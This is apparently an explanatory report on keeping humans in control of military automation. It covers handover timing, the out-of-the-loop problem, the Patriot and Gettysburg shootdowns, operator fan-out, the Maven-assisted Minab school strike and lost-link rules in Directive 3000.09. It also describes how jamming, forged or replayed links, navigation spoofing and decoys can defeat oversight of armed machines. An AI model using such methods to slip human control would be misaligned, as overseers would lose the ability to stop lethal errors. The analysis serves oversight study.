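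A confidence threshold does not help when the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. If the detector gives a launcher under a camouflage net a score of 2%, it will pass over it without requesting human input. The National Academies committee warns that neural networks can struggle with data only slightly different from their training data, and that their predictions can become dangerous as conditions drift from those in training. In 2022 it found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking for such drift or telling operators how well an AI system suited the problem at hand.

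Some triggers therefore have to come from outside the model, such as a weather instrument, a second kind of sensor that disagrees with the camera, or a map that shows a building site where the software reports a launcher. Operators can also check a random sample of the vehicles the detector did not flag, of which there are about 940 in the square. Checking one in 20 of them at ten seconds each would take about eight minutes. Over many flights, these checks could show how often the detector misses launchers, but any particular missed launcher would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

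### A budget of 40 seconds

Even a good trigger is useless if it comes too late. If an object approaches an air-defence post at 250 metres a second and the radar flags it 10 km away, it will arrive in 40 seconds. The times below are illustrative, not test results.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds elapsed | Distance left if flagged at 10 km | Distance left if flagged at 7 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
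| The machine classifies the object | 5 | 5 | 8.75 km | 5.75 km |
| The operator notices | 3 | 8 | 8 km | 5 km |
| The operator regains situation awareness | 15 | 23 | 4.25 km | 1.25 km |
| The operator decides | 10 | 33 | 1.75 km | Object has arrived |
| The command goes out | 2 | 35 | 1.25 km | Object has arrived |

If the first warning comes at 10 km, the handover succeeds with five seconds to spare. At 7 km the operator has only 28 seconds, and the object arrives halfway through the decision. The crew needs a warning when the object is at least 8.75 km away (250 m/s × 35 s), and in practice much farther away, because an interceptor also takes time to reach its target.

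The average also doesn't show how often the handover will fail. Suppose the time for regaining awareness has a standard deviation of 5 seconds and the time for deciding has one of 4. If the two times vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the total will exceed 40 seconds in about 22% of cases, yet a designer who tests only whether the average fits would approve the system.

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies review, cites a NATO working group that lists time to engage with the system and change its behaviour among the conditions for meaningful control. At 7 km the operator might be free to choose and have a working button, but would still not have enough time to do this.

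### People who only watch

The 15 seconds for regaining awareness are the largest part of the time budget, and automation tends to increase them. People who only monitor a machine are slower to notice that something is wrong and slower to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They stop working actively with the information, their attention fades, and they may not get the feedback they would get from doing the task themselves. Over longer periods, they can also lose the skill.

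In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, software that imitates a specialist's reasoning. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people kept while the system worked strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a breakdown (−0.34) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). The breakdown finding is less certain because only nine of the experiments measured it. The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For the search aircraft, that would be the step from "this looks like a launcher"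 to "attack this vehicle".

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interactions. Their doubt applies fairly strongly to a command post, where several people and machines interact with each other and with an enemy. The direction of the effect seems credible because it matches what happened in real air-defence units, but the correlations are not a sound basis for calculating how many seconds a crew will need.

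### What drivers can teach

Researchers have timed handovers most often in partly automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. On average, drivers first intervened, for example by braking or steering, 2.72 seconds after a request to take over or a critical event. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

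In studies that compared two conditions directly, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. Alerts with sound or vibration cut the time by about 1.4 seconds compared with purely visual ones, though only a few studies tested this. Drivers who had more time available took 1.35 seconds longer, so a slow response does not always mean the driver could not have responded faster. In the slowest condition, people had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

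*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also found that alerts cut take-over time by 64.7%. It linked urgent requests to 36.7% longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found faster responses in urgent situations. The two may define urgency differently. In the review, quicker take-overs also went with harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes.

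Speed is therefore a poor measure of handover quality. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that their meta-analysis did not measure the quality of take-overs, and that individual drivers could be much slower than average. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fully distracted driver needs more than 7 seconds, and that 10 is probably adequate. That is about three times the average first reaction time. It is also still unclear how automation affects drivers before the request comes. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on workload as mixed.

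These times do not carry over to combat. A driver can look up and see the road, while a drone operator sees only what the sensors and the link deliver. The driver chooses between braking and steering, and timing ends at the first movement, whereas the operator has to verify a target and think about civilians before acting. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and none involved an enemy trying to deceive the driver. The 2.72 seconds can support the illustrative figure of 3 seconds for noticing an alert, but not the 25 seconds for regaining awareness and deciding. The general lessons about audible alerts, free hands and practice are more likely to apply in combat.

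### Two shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found faults at almost every step of the handover.

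The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The cockpit may have shown no warning of this. Procedures existed for flying with a failed transponder, but the crew could not follow them without knowing it had failed.

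The Patriot crew had little chance to build situation awareness. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had about one minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting uses up the time budget but can also bring the information that makes the decision easy. The crew could not count on that, because a real missile would have hit them while they waited.

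*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry's longer list of causes is more useful to designers, because occasional transponder failures are inevitable.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the incident to operators at two Patriot batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a fuller account, though it is Hawley's own version and not an official finding. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and helped study the shootdowns afterwards.

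After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Then interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed the system to fire, and it did. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

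The officer thought the decision to fire was still to come, but the settings had already given it to the machine. Under the standby arrangement, an ordinary preparatory order became permission to shoot, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers that unfair hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

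The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put more emphasis on the system. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. With that much friendly traffic, misreading just one sortie in 10,000 would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board also criticised poor identification equipment and weak links between air-defence systems, and recommended more operator control over major actions.

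### Choosing among modes on Aegis ships

Hawley's main technical complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few ways to influence how the system chooses and engages targets. By contrast, crews using Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, can prepare rules for different threats and choose among modes that range from human approval of each shot to automatic fire at tracks that meet the rules. A captain can therefore allow automatic fire against fast, low missiles from one direction while people still decide about everything else.

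This lets the crew make part of the decision earlier, by debating the rules in port or before entering a dangerous area, when they have more than 40 seconds to decide. But they still have to know which rules and mode are active, and more settings mean more chances to be wrong about that. They also need accurate information about what is in the air.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, lacked such information on the night of 21 December 2024. It fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another. The two people in the destroyed jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, as recounted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They expected their identification equipment and their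 data link to the jets to be working, although both had been failing for weeks, and believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

A handover between people contributed to the incident. According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift changed in the ship's combat centre while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the fault in the identification system. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. This was the same kind of failure as the forgotten crane lorry on the invented flight, but it involved live missiles.

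The attempt to take back control was also slow. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet, but with the same delay, a longer series of launches could have continued unchecked. The Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, blamed a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the carrier's group. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart.

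Aegis's choice of modes lets a crew match the human role to the threat, but a crew that misreads the threat can choose the wrong mode or approve the wrong shot by hand. The Gettysburg case weakens any claim that a choice of modes solves the problem. It does not prove that Patriot's approach is just as good, since the two systems defend different things in different air traffic.

### What each remedy costs

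The most obvious remedy is to alert the crew earlier. Flagging the approaching object at 12 km instead of 10 km would give them 8 more seconds. But sensors get less information about a more distant object, so earlier alerts mean either accepting more false alarms or paying for better radar and for sensors placed further forward. The driving studies also suggest that people will use up part of any extra time.

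Keeping the person active shortens the handover. If the operator has been following the object since it appeared, noticing might take 1 second instead of 3, and regaining awareness 5 seconds instead of 15. The total would fall from 35 seconds to 23, short enough even for the warning time at 7 km. For this reason, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation, in which people keep part of the task. This gives the operator more work, often worsens routine performance, and reduces the number of machines one person can supervise.

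Close supervision can also be too slow. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack may overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every engagement. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles needed shooting down in that war, so the restriction was never tested against one.

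Practice helps with every handover, but it takes people and time. Hawley argues that operators often need more training when a system is automated, because they must understand a more complex system well enough to correct it. Patriot crews need to practice on difficult, ambiguous cases instead of fixed drills, and they need to stay in the job long enough to get good at it. Simulators can provide some of this practice, but they have trouble reproducing the extreme situations in which a person matters most.

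The remaining remedy is a safe default if nobody answers in time. On the invented flight, 60 seconds of silence count as a refusal. The worst immediate result is that a launcher survives, though it may later shoot down one of the crewed jets. An enemy who discovers the rule can also protect real launchers by surrounding them with decoys so that the operator runs out of time.

A ship that holds fire during a missile attack may be lost, so its captain may prefer that the system fire by default at anything that meets strict criteria. That default is only as safe as the criteria, and the Tornado that Patriot shot down had met Patriot's criteria. A force could change the default according to the threat, holding fire while friendly jets are returning and firing automatically during an attack. But each change is another handover, and everyone in the combat centre has to know it has happened.

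## One operator, many machines and many recommendations

The operator of the invented search aircraft has so far supervised only one machine. Armed forces want one person to supervise many, and they already use software that proposes targets faster than a headquarters staff could find them. In both cases, each person faces more transition points, and attending to one leaves less time for the others.

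### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to raise its performance again.

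machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can operate without help for 60 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of help, the formula gives 60/12 + 1 = 6 aircraft. The operator helps the other five during those 60 seconds and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

The two times are linked. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a more autonomous robot may take longer to instruct, which can cancel the gain from its longer neglect time. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it reaches its next problem later, but a slower search aircraft covers less ground in the same time.

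The formula also assumes an operator who never rests. With six aircraft, the operator in the example is busy 100% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would allow four aircraft, which take up 67% of the operator's time.

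Twelve seconds is also far too short for checking a target. If checking each alert takes 60 seconds, the invented detector overloads the operator of even a single aircraft. With the stricter setting that produces 12 alerts before the jamming, checking takes 12 of the 27 minutes, or 44% of the operator's time. A second aircraft would raise this to 89%, so under the 70% rule this operator can supervise only one.

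### When six aircraft ask at once

The formula assumes that requests for help are spread evenly over time, so it underestimates the delay when an enemy makes them arrive together, as it has good reason to do. If an enemy jams satellite navigation but leaves the control link intact, all six aircraft could lose their position and request help in the same second. The operator needs 12 seconds for each, so the last aircraft would wait 60 seconds. At 40 metres a second, it would fly 2.4 km in that time.

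Requests bunch up even without an enemy. If both times vary randomly around their averages, following the exponential distribution used in textbook queueing models, a request waits about 17 seconds on average. About four of the six aircraft are then working properly at any moment, instead of the five that the formula implies.

Several operators could share the aircraft. NASA's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* applies queueing theory to teams of pilots who manage a group of aircraft together. Suppose two operators have six aircraft each and the jamming affects only one group. If the other six need nothing at the time, the operators can split the requests, and the longest wait falls from 60 seconds to 24. If the jamming affects all twelve, sharing doesn't shorten the longest wait. Sharing also means that operators take over aircraft whose history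 they don't know, such as one that has already flagged the crane lorry.

### Needs that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 17-second wait, the estimate for the example falls from six to about three. This is somewhat too low, because a smaller fleet would have a shorter queue.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help. The researchers counted the second kind of waiting only when the operator was doing nothing else, so a heavy workload did not cause most of the delay. Including all the waiting lowered the estimated number of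 aircraft one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

More automation did not remove the problem. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, and the estimate still fell by 36%. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the long unnoticed waits are consistent with the out-of-the-loop problem that larger studies have found.

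Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, give another reason why the usual formulas overestimate fan-out. They distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their experiment, both of the most common models overestimated fan-out, and their own model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between these two times grows. A poor mental model therefore reduces the number of machines a person can supervise, even if the machines are excellent. If the operator in the example checks each aircraft after 30 seconds instead of 60, fan-out drops to 3.5. An operator who waits 90 seconds leaves each aircraft in trouble for 30 seconds.

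### Experiments with fleets and swarms

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed the fleet above a miniature city. During each seven-minute session, the researchers paused the simulation three times to ask questions such as how many drones had stopped, and why. The last column of the table is the average per drone multiplied by the size of the fleet.

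| Drones | Awareness of drone status (1 = perfect) | Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

The larger fleets got more done, but their pilots knew less about the individual drones. The site had only 532 inspection points, so each of the 15 drones may have inspected fewer points partly because little work remained. Pilots with five drones often rerouted them to improve the inspection, while pilots with 15 mostly left them alone and dealt with failures. One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

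This way of working suits building inspection, where a drone with a problem usually triggers an alert. It is much riskier with weapons, because an aircraft that misidentifies a lorry with high confidence does not trigger one.

Fleet size can also change during a mission, for instance when a workstation fails and its drones pass to another operator. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of moving drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it compared with keeping the number the same. After small reductions, people still reported a higher workload than the new number would normally cause. A force could therefore transfer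 drones a few at a time where the situation allows. However, the task was much simpler than real supervision, and the participants were not trained operators.

In a field exercise run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), two trained commanders took turns directing swarms of air and ground vehicles in a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that 96% of the estimates of their workload, which were based on body sensors and models, fell in the normal range.

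The commanders managed this because they rarely dealt with individual vehicles. For example, they ordered the swarm to survey a building, and software chose which vehicles to send. When they had to pick vehicles by hand, one commander said, they could not "split attention to focus on any higher level tasks". Network delays also caused strain. At one point, position data lagged by half a minute or more, and the commander kept giving orders while, in their own words, "flying blind".

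The exercise provides little evidence on whether one person can make 100 decisions about force. The "targets" were printed tags that a camera could read easily, so nobody had to judge whether an object was a launcher or a crane. The phrase "one operator" also leaves out many other people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper from the same DARPA programme, lists five human roles around its swarm, including an engineer who investigated faults and field staff who deployed and maintained the vehicles.

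### When a recommendation becomes a decision

With decision-support software, the transition point is the moment when a recommendation becomes a decision. This moment can be hard to identify, because a proposed target may pass through several people who each add a detail or click a button. It is also easy to skip checking the recommendation at this point. An unchecked recommendation looks the same afterwards as a carefully checked one, whereas an operator can see when an unattended aircraft eventually drifts off course.

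The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence, and proposes targets and weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The same system could therefore give a reviewer a target, its priority and the legal case for attacking it.

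The United States used Maven when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, though counts differ. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation still in use. A wall had separated the two for about a decade, and a 2018 satellite image showed the school's painted walls and football pitch.

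NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest public account, a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Analysts had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system that was not connected to the database. The order for an overwhelming first assault then shortened the time for checking targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Cuts under Defense Secretary Hegseth had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and the rules did not require such a review.

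The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that users of such tools often form an understanding of them that differs from the contract, which is a plausible explanation for the staff's expectation. If that is what happened here, the staff had a wrong mental model of Maven, because they thought somebody or something was checking the age of the data while the company considered this the government's job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind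 a target for signs that the target should be ruled out.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* emphasises that the public reporting does not establish that software independently chose to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. Former military officials blame people rather than AI, because people had supplied the stale data. Maven recognises objects with roughly 60% accuracy, according to Pentagon figures cited by Military Times, but this probably mattered little because the error was already in the database. None of this rules out over-reliance, since a person with final authority can still approve whatever appears on the screen.

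The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the strike as of 26 November, O'Connor reported. It opened the inquiry in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. More than 120 House Democrats asked that month whether a human had verified the target, but the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued. Officials later told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been effectively complete for several months, although a spokesperson said it was still under way. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

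### Was there time to check?

The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, while 20 working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes. If every target needed two of those 20 reviewers, each reviewer would have about 14 minutes per target.

The rate of strikes also doesn't measure the rate of review, because many first-day targets came from plans that staff had prepared before the war. For example, 20 people working eight hours a day for ten days could spend 96 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from reacting to targets that appear during combat, especially when the attacker chooses when to start. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie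 Endowment told Newsweek that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

The rate alone therefore cannot show whether the review was real. Four other facts would help, but little about them is public.

| Fact | What it would show | How it can mislead | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | How many qualified people checked targets, and their other duties | A large staff may spend its time preparing strikes instead of questioning them | The civilian-harm team had one person; the number of target reviewers is not public |
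| Time per case | Whether reviewers had time to look at the evidence | An average can hide hundreds of approvals that took seconds | Officials say time was short but give no figure |
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever refused a recommendation | They may reject the wrong cases | Not public |
| Independent sources | Whether anyone compared the recommendation with evidence from elsewhere | Two reports may repeat one old entry | The 2019 observations were in an unconnected system |

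A rejection rate means little unless somebody knows how many recommendations were wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who reject 5% at random will reject 50 targets and look fairly strict, but on average they will catch only two or three of the errors. A commander can measure this in an exercise by adding cases known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

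Independent evidence probably matters most. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and do so independently, only 1% of errors will get past both. If both rely on the same database entry, they can easily miss the same 10%. At Minab, a reviewer with 29 minutes and only the old database entry might well have approved the strike, whereas one with five minutes and a recent satellite image could have seen the school.

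### Approval in name only

Critics of machine-assisted targeting fear that human approval will remain only as a formality. Madison and colleagues, who work mostly for the US Army, accept the principle, from the debate on autonomous weapons, that pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not an acceptable level of control. They extend this concern to software that supports command decisions. Automation bias will make approval a formality if recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them, the evidence comes from the system that made the recommendation, and refusing takes more effort than agreeing.

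Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that this happened before AI. Software that copies the existing process can make the same mistake faster. On this view, putting a person back at every step would not help much if that person shared the assumption.

Supporters reply that machine help can improve human judgement. Cooper argues that AI tools help leaders pick out the information that matters and decide faster and more wisely. Madison and colleagues also expect future systems to let commanders and their staff make more and better decisions. The DARPA exercise gives this some support, since its commanders could think about larger questions only when software allocated the vehicles.

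Whether this happens in targeting depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose 20 analysts, working around the clock, each need two hours to assemble the file on a target and 15 minutes to check it. Together they can handle 213 targets a day. If software cuts the assembly to five minutes and the number of targets stays the same, they can spend more than two hours checking each one. At 1,000 targets a day they have about 24 minutes for each check, still more than the original 15. At 3,000 they have less than five. The software can therefore improve or weaken the review, depending on the number of targets, and Feldstein says armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

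Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. With 1,000 targets a day, the 20 analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 900 easy cases, such as missile launchers in open desert, and still have almost two and a half hours for each of the other 100. This is the best case for machine help, but it requires a sound way to identify the hard cases. The school in Minab would probably have counted as easy, because the database had listed it as a military site for years. A safer rule would treat every target without a recent, independent confirmation as hard, however certain the recommendation looks.

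## What the machine may do when the link is lost

Every check described so far, from the operator's 60 seconds per alert to the reviewer with a recent satellite image, needs a connection between people and the machine or its data. A communications-denied environment is one where jamming, terrain, distance or the need for radio silence cuts the link between operator and machine. Once the link is cut, people can influence what the machine does only through decisions they have already made.

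### How links fail

A jammer drowns out a radio signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the ground station is 50 km from the aircraft and an equally powerful jammer is 5 km from it, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the operator's command. Hills and the curve of the earth also block signals. An antenna 10 metres high can reach an aircraft flying at 100 metres from up to about 54 km away, but only from about 36 km if the aircraft drops to 30 metres.

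Radio silence differs from other causes of a lost link because the force chooses it, usually so that the enemy cannot locate its transmitters. The people beside those transmitters are also targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week to an elite Russian drone unit. The enemy decides when jamming starts, but a commander who plans a radio silence knows when it will begin and can have the operator check every open target just before.

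A link can also degrade without failing completely. If it is slow, the operator sees an old picture, and a moving lorry is no longer where the screen shows it. Jamming can also block the link in only one direction. A jammer near the aircraft blocks the commands going up but not the video coming down, so the operator can watch an attack but not stop it. If the jammer is near the ground station, it blocks the video instead, and the operator has to give commands without seeing anything.

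A forged link is more dangerous than a lost one because it does not trigger the aircraft's lost-link behaviour. An enemy could record the operator's messages at minute 12 and replay them at minute 30, which is why the team's trigger table specifies a "valid" signal. Each message needs a digital signature and a counter or time stamp so that the aircraft ignores old ones. False satellite-navigation signals can defeat the limit on where the aircraft may attack. If they shift its estimated position by 3 km, it could attack a vehicle well outside the permitted square while its log records the attack as inside.

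### Five lost-link behaviours

| Behaviour | What people decided beforehand | What nobody can now correct | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The route home, the height and the landing place | A route that crosses friendly air defences whose crews do not expect it | The search ends with about 33 square kilometres still to cover |
| Loiter | The place to circle and the longest wait | A position that has become dangerous for the aircraft | Fuel, time, and an aircraft that is easy to find |
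| Abort | How to end the flight quickly, for example by ditching in a set place | The presence of people where it comes down | The aircraft, and perhaps its secrets |
| Continue to a target already chosen by a person | The individual vehicle and the latest time for the attack | Civilians who arrive, a crew that surrenders, a camera that has locked on to another vehicle | Targets that the operator had not approved in time |
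| Search and select within set limits | Target types, area, time, number of attacks, places to avoid | All of these, and every misidentification | Fewest missed targets, but missiles wasted on wrong ones and a risk to friendly troops |

The first three behaviours involve no force, and planners often combine them. For example, the hypothetical aircraft could circle for three minutes where it last had a link, in case the link returns, and then fly home.

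It could also keep searching with its weapons made safe. After the three minutes of waiting, it would have ten minutes left, enough to cover 25 square kilometres and record two or three launchers on average. But nobody would see the recordings until after minute 40, too late for the crewed jets, which are due to cross the square at minute 35.

The important distinction is between the fourth and fifth behaviours. In the fourth, a person has looked at a particular vehicle and decided that the aircraft may attack it, while in the fifth, a person has approved a description and the software selects the objects that fit. The aircraft in the trigger table follows a stricter rule than either, cancelling every approval it has not yet carried out. This rule is simple and easy to test, but ten seconds of jamming can save a launcher that the operator correctly identified a moment earlier.

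### The lost-communications clause

American policy once drew this line explicitly. Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required them to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an "authorized human operator" had not already selected. The word "degraded" extended the rule to slow and patchy links. The rule therefore allowed the fourth behaviour but not the fifth.

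An aircraft that chose its own targets when jammed could still be approved, but only at a very senior level. The clause was part of a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process, and the next paragraph let three senior officials approve weapons outside that list.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no such clause, but its definitions preserve much of the clause's effect. An aircraft that starts to select targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, as saying that one aim was to clarify the language. That is consistent with the view that the deletion tidied the text without changing the policy.

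The two versions still differ, however. The old clause required the designers of every armed uncrewed platform of this kind to plan for a failed link, and testers could check whether they had. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. If a software fault made a semi-autonomous aircraft fire at new targets when its link dropped, its design would have directly violated the 2012 clause. Under the 2023 text, the aircraft would still be a semi-autonomous weapon, though one that had failed, and the fault would fall under the general rules on testing and on minimising failures. Those rules include jamming among the causes of failure, but so did the 2012 rules, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

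The 2012 version required a weapon to complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The 2023 version is stricter, adding limits on geographic area and other relevant constraints.

The 2023 version of the directive also relies more on communications links in its exemption for defensive weapons. Both versions exempt some of these weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them. In 2012 the exemption covered only weapons that defended crewed bases or were carried on the crewed platforms they defended. Since 2023 it has also covered networked weapons located away from the base they defend, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Under the directive's definition, an operator must be able to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage. If the operator is somewhere else, that ability depends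 on a link, and the directive has no specific rule for when the link fails.

The 2023 text is still the latest known version. The White House memorandum that ordered its revision requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes" of a system and correct it as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct an aircraft while its link is jammed. To allow search and selection without a link, the Pentagon will have to explain in the new text how limits set before launch can count as control. Otherwise, it will have to restore something like the 2012 clause.

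### Instructions written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt suggests setting such limits through an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons. It resembles the advance care directive in medicine, which records which treatments a patient accepts or refuses in case they later cannot speak. People deliberate while they have time and authorise beforehand what a system may do in foreseeable situations where they will be unable to decide. Devitt has in mind operations that are too fast for a person to follow, or so slow that nobody could stay alert throughout, but the scheme also fits a predictable loss of communications.

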